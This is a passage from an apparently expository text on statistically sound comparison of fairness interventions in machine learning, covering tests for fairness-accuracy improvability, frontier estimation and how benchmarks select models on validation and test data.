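Taufiq and colleagues checked published methods against these intervals on two tabular datasets, face photographs and online comments. For adversarial training, 45% of the results had a violation above the upper limit, which suggests that a better model was available. The figure was 35% for a postprocessing method and 3% for a method based on kernel density estimates. The postprocessing result is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's finding because it concerns a different method and a single base classifier. Hardly any results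 fell below the lower limit, which supports the guesses for Δ(h).

The 95% confidence applies to one model and one point on the curve at a time. Someone who compares hundreds of results with the whole curve should expect some to fall outside by chance.

### Testing whether a model can be improved

A more direct question is whether some other algorithm beats a given one on every count. US law often makes this important, since a practice that disadvantages one group may be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same legitimate purpose. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, propose a test for such an alternative:

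1. Divide the data at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Search the training part for an algorithm that seems more accurate for both groups and fairer than the existing one.
3. On the test part, calculate a p-value for each of the three improvements with the bootstrap, and keep the largest.
4. Repeat with new random divisions, and take the median of the p-values.
5. Conclude that an improvement exists if the median is below half the chosen significance level.

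Repeating the procedure makes the result less dependent on one lucky division, and harder to manipulate by trying many divisions and reporting the best. The level has to be halved, so a test at the 5% level requires a median p-value below 0.025. If no improvement exists, each division has at most a 2.5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.025, so the share of divisions that do so is at most 2.5% on average. A median below 0.025 requires that share to reach at least one half, which can therefore happen at most 5% of the time. This holds however closely the divisions are related, but halving the level usually makes the test less likely to detect a real improvement.

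Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in an intensive care-management programme. The algorithm automatically enrolled patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile. They found that linear classifiers could make the selection much fairer without making it less accurate. They couldn't show that large gains in accuracy were possible without a loss of fairness.

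The same reasoning applies to a model that has missed the test frontier. On test data, M2 was 0.002 more accurate than M1 and its fairness violation was 0.06 lower. With 2,000 test people and the earlier standard errors for the difference between similar models, the p-values are about 0.36 for accuracy and 0.04 for fairness. The p-value for the claim that M2 is better on both is the larger of the two, so the test data don't establish that claim. If M2's true lead in accuracy is 0.002, a single test at the 5% level would need about 40,000 people to have a 50% chance of detecting it.

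A high p-value doesn't show that a model is on the population frontier either. The sample may be too small, or the search may have missed a better algorithm. The test works with almost any restriction on which algorithms are allowed, but it is sure to detect an existing improvement in large samples only if the search method is sure to find one. The test also doesn't show that a particular replacement is an improvement. To choose a replacement, Auerbach and colleagues recommend running the search again on all the data.

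Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, estimate the frontier itself, without searching for a rival model. They consider every rule that turns a person's characteristics into a probability of a positive decision. Each rule has an average loss for each of two groups, and a smaller gap between the two losses means a fairer rule. The achievable pairs of losses form a convex set. Liu and Molinari use a sample to estimate the set's support function, which describes its boundary by giving how far the set extends in each direction.

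For a given algorithm, they also draw the region of all pairs that would be at least as good for both groups and at least as fair. The algorithm is on the frontier exactly when a straight line can separate this region from the achievable set. If the data rule out such a line, a better algorithm exists.

This covers all rules instead of a fixed list, but it relies on large samples and strong assumptions about smoothness. The number of times the expected loss can be differentiated with respect to the characteristics must be at least 1.5 times the number of characteristics, so ten characteristics require 15 derivatives. The characteristics must also vary smoothly. Many columns in census data don't, and Liu and Molinari suggest adding a little random noise to such characteristics.

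Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the approach to allow separate measures of accuracy and fairness, and to handle missing outcomes. A bank, for instance, learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan, so no amount of data on past borrowers can fully reveal the frontier for all applicants. If Liu and colleagues assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with and without loans would repay at the same rate, they can estimate the frontier and construct a confidence set for it. Without that assumption, they can only find a range of possible frontiers, and only for certain measures. In some cases this is still enough to show that an existing yes-or-no rule is off the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes were, and to construct a better one.

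### An upper bound for every classifier

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, ask how accurate any classifier could be under a given fairness limit, with unlimited data and computing power. They attribute the gap between a trained model and this ideal to choices made in developing the model, and any unfairness or inaccuracy that remains in the ideal to the data.

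Searching all classifiers directly is impossible, but accuracy and equalized odds depend only on the error rates. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, this leaves four numbers, a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each group. To determine which combinations of the four a classifier can achieve, Wang and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision. A classifier bases its predictions on people's recorded characteristics, so the predictions can't be more informative about group and outcome than the characteristics are.

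This requirement gives infinitely many constraints on the four numbers. The algorithm adds them step by step and finds the highest accuracy possible under those added so far. Stopping early leaves in some combinations of the four numbers that no classifier can achieve, so the result is an upper bound on the frontier.

On Adult and COMPAS, the best existing interventions came close to the bound. Wang and colleagues conclude that little can be gained from benchmarking new interventions on these datasets. The small gap also suggests that the true differences between the leading interventions are small, so their ranking could easily depend on luck in selection. The interventions became much less effective when one group had more missing data than another.

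The bound assumes perfect knowledge of how characteristics, groups and outcomes are distributed. With real data, researchers must estimate this distribution, and any errors carry over to the bound, so it isn't a confidence limit. The kind of model that someone can train may also be unable to reach the bound. Taufiq and colleagues raise this objection to theoretical frontiers in general, and when they checked one on Adult, none of the methods they tried achieved it.

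## How should tuned fairness interventions be compared?

A guarantee covers one selected model, but most fairness papers compare methods, claiming that a new intervention gives better trade-offs than older ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how many candidate models each method had, which data the researchers used to choose among them, and which results they reported.

### Studies that select on validation data

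In *FAIR*, Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues (2020) presented an intervention that learns how much weight to give each training example. They compared four versions of it with seven other methods, varying the strength of each method's fairness setting. They found the Pareto frontier on validation data, then reported how the models on that frontier performed on test data. They reasoned that building a frontier is a way of selecting models, so the reported scores should come from different data.

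Their tables include selected models that did badly on test data, so readers can see some of the misses. On the Adult income data, a random forest trained on reweighted data had an AUC of 0.888 and a gap in true positive rates of 0.143. It had been on a validation frontier, but a FAIR model in the same table dominates it on test data, with an AUC of 0.891, a gap of 0.109, and results at least as fair on the other two measures. The German credit data, which has only 150 people in its test set, has a more extreme case. One selected model had an AUC of 0.547 and a gap of 0.283, while another from the same method had an AUC of 0.766 and a gap of 0.167, and was at least as fair on the other measures.

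The weaker part of the study is how it ranks methods. Petrović and colleagues consider a method better if it contributes more models to the joint frontier, but the methods had different numbers of candidates. The four FAIR versions and two of the competitors had eight settings each, and the other five competitors had five each, so FAIR supplied 32 of the 73 candidates, or 44%. On Adult, it supplied 10 of the 20 models in the frontier table, which is little more than its share of the candidates. The hospital readmission data are better evidence for FAIR, because all six frontier models were FAIR models. If places on the frontier went to candidates at random, this would happen about 0.5% of the time.

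Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, predicted hiring scores from 24,000 synthetic CVs. They asked whether adversarial training could replace the removal of gendered words from applicants' biographies. For each of several weights α on fairness, they ran 50 trials and kept the best on validation data. They then found the frontier of these winners and discarded any that broke the limit

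error(α) ≤ (1 + δ) × error(0),

where δ is the tolerance. From the rest they took the settings that gave the most similar score distributions for men and women, retrained the model on the full training set and tested it once.

They set δ to 0.3 for the original biographies and 0.1 for those without gendered words, because the original text has stronger gender cues and needs a larger tolerance for trading accuracy for fairness. If both versions had an error of 0.050 at α = 0, the error limits would be 0.065 and 0.055. A difference in fairness between the two versions could then come partly from the different tolerances. Comparisons of training methods on the same version don't have this problem.

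*Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same validation rule to every method. The rule selects the candidate with the lowest average of two fairness gaps among those with at least 95% of the ordinary model's accuracy. If no candidate qualifies, it selects the most accurate one.

That second clause matters on a bank marketing dataset. The ordinary model had an accuracy of 90.7%, which puts the limit at about 86.2%, but seven of the nine competing methods had test accuracies between 59% and 73%. Unless their accuracy fell sharply between validation and test, none of their candidates met the limit, so the rule selected these methods' models for accuracy but the new method's model for fairness. Accuracies this low also suggest that the search found no workable settings for these seven methods.

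Shi and colleagues describe the limit as 95% of the "displayed" accuracy, which may mean the accuracy in their results tables. If that accuracy was measured on the test set, a little test information influenced the selection, though in the same way for every method.

### Frontiers built from test results

Other studies skip the validation step when they build a frontier. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* compares three ways of weighting training rows on 11 datasets: equal weights, weights calculated with a formula, and weights found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best ones found so far. Each method produced 1,000 random forests on each of 20 random splits, and the hypervolume was calculated from the test frontier of all 1,000. The study follows an earlier procedure by La Cava.

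This design is careful in using equal numbers of candidates and paired tests over 20 splits, but the 1,000 forests with equal weights differ only in their random seeds, as do the 1,000 with formula weights. The genetic algorithm's forests share a seed within each run and differ in their weights, so they are likely to cover a wider range of trade-offs, which tends to increase hypervolume. Evolved weights were significantly better than both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets for accuracy and demographic parity. This shows that varying the weights gives a better set of models to choose from than varying the seed, but not that someone who needs one model should prefer evolved weights to the formula. A closer comparison would also vary the strength of the formula's weights, for example by mixing them with equal weights in different proportions.

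Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, adjust the scores of an existing model without using anyone's group membership when making decisions. They want to give lenders a range of models with different levels of bias to choose from later. Their algorithm calculates test results for every adjusted model and keeps only the models on the outer envelope of those results.

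The paper splits each real dataset in half for training and testing and describes no validation set. The test half was also used to decide when to stop training the original model and which of 100 hyperparameter settings to use for it. All the methods then started from this model, so they shared any advantage it gained from the test data. But the methods had very different numbers of candidates. An optimal transport method, which moves the groups' score distributions closer together, had 15, while rescaling the model's inputs had about 2,300 and each of the new methods had about 400.

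The method with 15 candidates did best on the bank marketing data, so luck from a large search can't explain its lead. Tree rebalancing, which changes the weights of the decision trees inside the model, did worst. Franks and Miroshnikov attributed this to overfitting, which is plausible because only 2,261 of the 41,188 people were in the protected age group. They changed the training loss so that it no longer used the true outcomes, and the revised version came close to the best method on the same test data. But the test results had prompted the change, so measuring how much it helps would require new data.

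A frontier built from test results has a narrower use: it shows the best trade-offs that any selection rule could have achieved with a method's models on that test set. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one, because if a method falls short even when its models are chosen with hindsight, a better selection rule wouldn't have fixed that.

### How well does tuned ordinary training do?

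NH-Fair, the image benchmark in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, responds to studies that tuned their baselines poorly or used the same training settings for every method. It compares ordinary training with 13 interventions on seven datasets, using 100 to 200 hyperparameter searches for each method on each dataset, and averages the results over five runs.

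The benchmark selects models in two stages, both based on the accuracy (or AUC, for medical images) of two groups on validation data. It first chooses a baseline from the models with ordinary training, picking the one closest to an ideal point that combines the best result seen for each group. It then sorts each intervention's candidates into four zones and selects from the first zone in the table that isn't empty.

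| Zone | Compared with the baseline | Selected candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Better for both groups | Smallest gap between groups |
| Sub-optimal | Better for the disadvantaged group, worse for the other | Smallest gap between groups |
| Degradation | Worse for both groups | Closest to the baseline |
| Unwanted | Worse for the disadvantaged group, better for the other | None |

The published averages allow 90 comparisons between an intervention and ordinary training. The intervention had higher overall accuracy or AUC and a gap that was no larger in only 20 of them. Twelve of those 20 came from two datasets, Fitz17k (skin images) and Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds, with no human groups).

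RandAugment, which randomly alters training images and doesn't use group labels, was the most consistent method. It raised overall accuracy or AUC on all seven datasets and matched or raised the result for the worst-off group. But it mostly helped both groups, so the gap between them narrowed on only two datasets.

NH-Fair also tests whether the methods' average ranks differ significantly. It ranks 13 methods on seven datasets, so two average ranks must differ by about 6.9 places, out of a possible 12, to be significantly different at the 5% level. The test could easily miss real differences, so a lack of significance doesn't show that two methods are equally good.

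Only 49 of the benchmark's 90 selected results were in the same zone on test data as on validation data. On test data, 13 were in the unwanted zone, from which the rule never selects on validation data. DFR, which retrains a network's final layer on a small balanced set, was in the optimal zone for all seven datasets on validation data but for only two on test data. One of its settings adds training data to the balanced set, which suggests that the set otherwise comes from the validation data. If so, DFR was validated on data it had already been fitted to.

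Some decline from validation to test was likely for every intervention, because the benchmark selects candidates for beating the baseline on validation data. It selects the baseline by a different rule. To measure the effect of this selection, researchers could enter ordinary training a second time, with new random seeds, as a placebo intervention. Some of its candidates would probably land in the optimal zone by luck. The test results of the selected one would show how large an improvement the procedure reports when there is none.

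### Choices in the training pipeline

A comparison's result can also depend on settings unrelated to fairness. NH-Fair's main search tried two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. A follow-up experiment tried two more, AdamW and Adagrad, for ordinary training only. The table shows what happens to the 12 wins on Fitz17k and Waterbirds if the baseline uses either of these additional optimisers. Utility is AUC for Fitz17k and accuracy for Waterbirds, and all scores are in per cent.

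| Dataset | Main baseline: utility, gap | New baseline: utility, gap | Interventions that beat the main baseline | Interventions that beat the new baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitz17k | 89.74, 2.92 | 91.37, 2.11 (AdamW) | 7 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | 85.63, 2.87 | 87.77, 1.35 (Adagrad) | 5 | 0 |

All 12 wins disappear, which shows that a baseline can look weak because the search left out one ordinary setting. The interventions could still be useful, since they might also improve with a new optimiser. Two of them still had accuracies at least 2 points higher than the new Waterbirds baseline, with gaps only slightly larger. This table also uses a favourable optimiser for each dataset, picked after seeing the results, which is a form of selection on test data.

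### What a fair comparison requires

Every intervention should have the same number of candidates. In the earlier example of 2,000 people, if all candidates were equally good, the fairest-looking of 32 would seem about 2 points fairer than the fairest-looking of 5 by luck alone. A frontier built from test scores includes this luck. Selecting on validation data keeps it out of the test scores, but a larger search can also find models that are truly better, so comparing searches of different sizes still mixes the effect of the method with the effect of more tuning.

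Researchers who already have cohorts of different sizes can correct for this without training more models. They can draw 5 of the 32 candidates at random, apply the selection rule, record the selected model's test result, and average over many draws.

Giving each method the same number of candidates doesn't help much if one method's candidates are nearly identical, such as random forests that differ only in their seeds. Each method's candidates need to cover a range of strengths for its fairness setting. All methods also need the same options for the settings they share, such as the optimiser.

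Researchers should use the same selection rule for every method, including ordinary training, and fix it before they see any results. The rule should specify the tolerance and what happens when no candidate qualifies. Otherwise researchers could pick a rule that favors their own method. Han and colleagues found that each of four methods won under at least one reasonable rule.

A comparison should also specify exactly how to calculate fairness. Petrović and colleagues define one of their measures as the average of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates. One of their models on Adult has a gap of 0.117 in true positive rates, so it should score at least 0.058 on this measure, but its reported score is 0.040. They probably averaged signed gaps, which partly cancel when they have opposite signs, so the model looks fairer than it would under their stated definition.

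Researchers should use test labels only to score the selected models. They shouldn't use them to decide when to stop training, which settings to use, which models to plot or how to revise a method. They should choose postprocessing thresholds using validation data.

A single split isn't enough, given that nearly half of the selected results in NH-Fair changed zone between validation and test. Researchers should repeat the whole procedure, including the tuning, on several random splits. The results won't be independent, because the splits share most of their people, so the usual standard error is too small. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between two methods over J splits, a common correction replaces s/√J with

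s × √(1/J + n_test/n_rest),

where n_test is the number of test people and n_rest is the number used for training and validation. Adding splits reduces the first term but not the second.

Comparisons should report an interval for the difference between two methods on the same splits, because ranks don't show how small a difference is. Shi and colleagues report that their method came first or second in 30 of 48 comparisons. In one of these, on a dataset of online biographies, its fairness gap was 9.01, second to another method's 8.87. The standard deviations were 0.59 and 1.13, so the order could easily be due to chance.

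Finally, plots should show each selected model at its validation and test positions, joined by an arrow. A selected model that is dominated on the test data should stay in the plot, because a user would have chosen it. A study of whole sets of models can also report their optimistic and pessimistic frontiers.

### Objections

NH-Fair used more than 10,000 GPU hours, so repeating a study of that size on ten splits would take more than 100,000. Researchers with large networks may have to tune once and retrain only the selected settings on new splits, which leaves out the uncertainty from tuning. They can also resample the people in the test set using saved predictions, which takes almost no compute but leaves out the uncertainty from both tuning and training. A smaller search space also reduces the compute needed. NH-Fair found that the optimiser, its learning rate and the pretrained starting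 weights affected results more than batch size, weight decay or network depth.

Models trained on tables of personal records need much less compute. Cruz and Hardt used about 1.9 processor hours per model, on datasets with up to 2.3 million rows. Comparing two interventions and ordinary training, with 50 candidates each on ten splits, means training 1,500 models. That would take about 2,800 processor hours at the same rate, or less on smaller datasets.

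Some groups are too small for any of these comparisons to give a clear answer. With the earlier standard errors, a test set would need about 19,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two similar models' fairness gaps, and many standard datasets are smaller. Repeating the splits doesn't add people, and merging small groups can hide differences that matter. One method may still do better consistently across several datasets. If neither does, the right conclusion is that the data are insufficient to rank them, which is more useful than naming a winner when the result depends on a few people.

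People also disagree about how much accuracy to give up for fairness, so any single selection rule seems arbitrary. Researchers can fix several relative weights for accuracy and fairness in advance and report the difference between the methods at each. If one method leads at every weight, readers don't have to agree on which weight is right. If the lead changes, they can look up the weight closest to their own view. Since a weighted sum can't select models in non-convex parts of the frontier, it is also useful to compare the fairest models within a few accuracy tolerances. These comparisons require no more training, because every rule chooses from the same candidates.

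### A protocol for two interventions

Suppose researchers have data on 20,000 people and want to compare intervention A, which adds a fairness penalty to gradient boosting, with intervention B, which reweights the training rows.

1. Before training, they choose constraint violation as the fairness measure and the equal-weight average of accuracy and fairness as the main selection rule, with ties going to the more accurate model. They decide that a difference below 0.5 points in this average doesn't matter in practice.
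2. They draw 50 settings each for A, B and ordinary gradient boosting, using the same ranges for the settings that all three share.
3. They divide the people at random into 12,000 for training, 4,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing.
4. They train all 150 models, pick one from each cohort on validation data, and save the choices.
5. They score the three selected models on test data and subtract B's average from A's.
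6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 on nine more random splits.

The ten differences, in percentage points, might be 1.2, 0.4, 1.9, −0.3, 0.8, 1.5, 0.1, 1.1, 0.6 and 1.7. Their mean is 0.9 and their standard deviation is 0.71. The usual standard error would be 0.71/√10 ≈ 0.23, which gives a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.4 and suggests that A is clearly better. With the correction, the standard error is

0.71 × √(1/10 + 4,000/16,000) ≈ 0.42,

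and the interval runs from about −0.05 to 1.85. The data therefore don't quite establish that A is better. They do make it unlikely that B is better by as much as 0.5 points, the smallest difference that matters, so choosing A would be reasonable if it costs no more to train.

On one split, A's selected model might have an accuracy of 0.842 and a violation of 0.06 on validation data, but 0.838 and 0.09 on test data. Another of A's candidates might do better on both measures on test data, with 0.840 and 0.07. The researchers still plot the selected model with its arrow and use its score. Switching to the other candidate would give A an advantage that users could not get, because they have to choose a model without seeing the test results.

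If A's lead holds up, the researchers can unprocess the candidates from both cohorts to check whether the penalty improved the underlying scores or only moved the thresholds.
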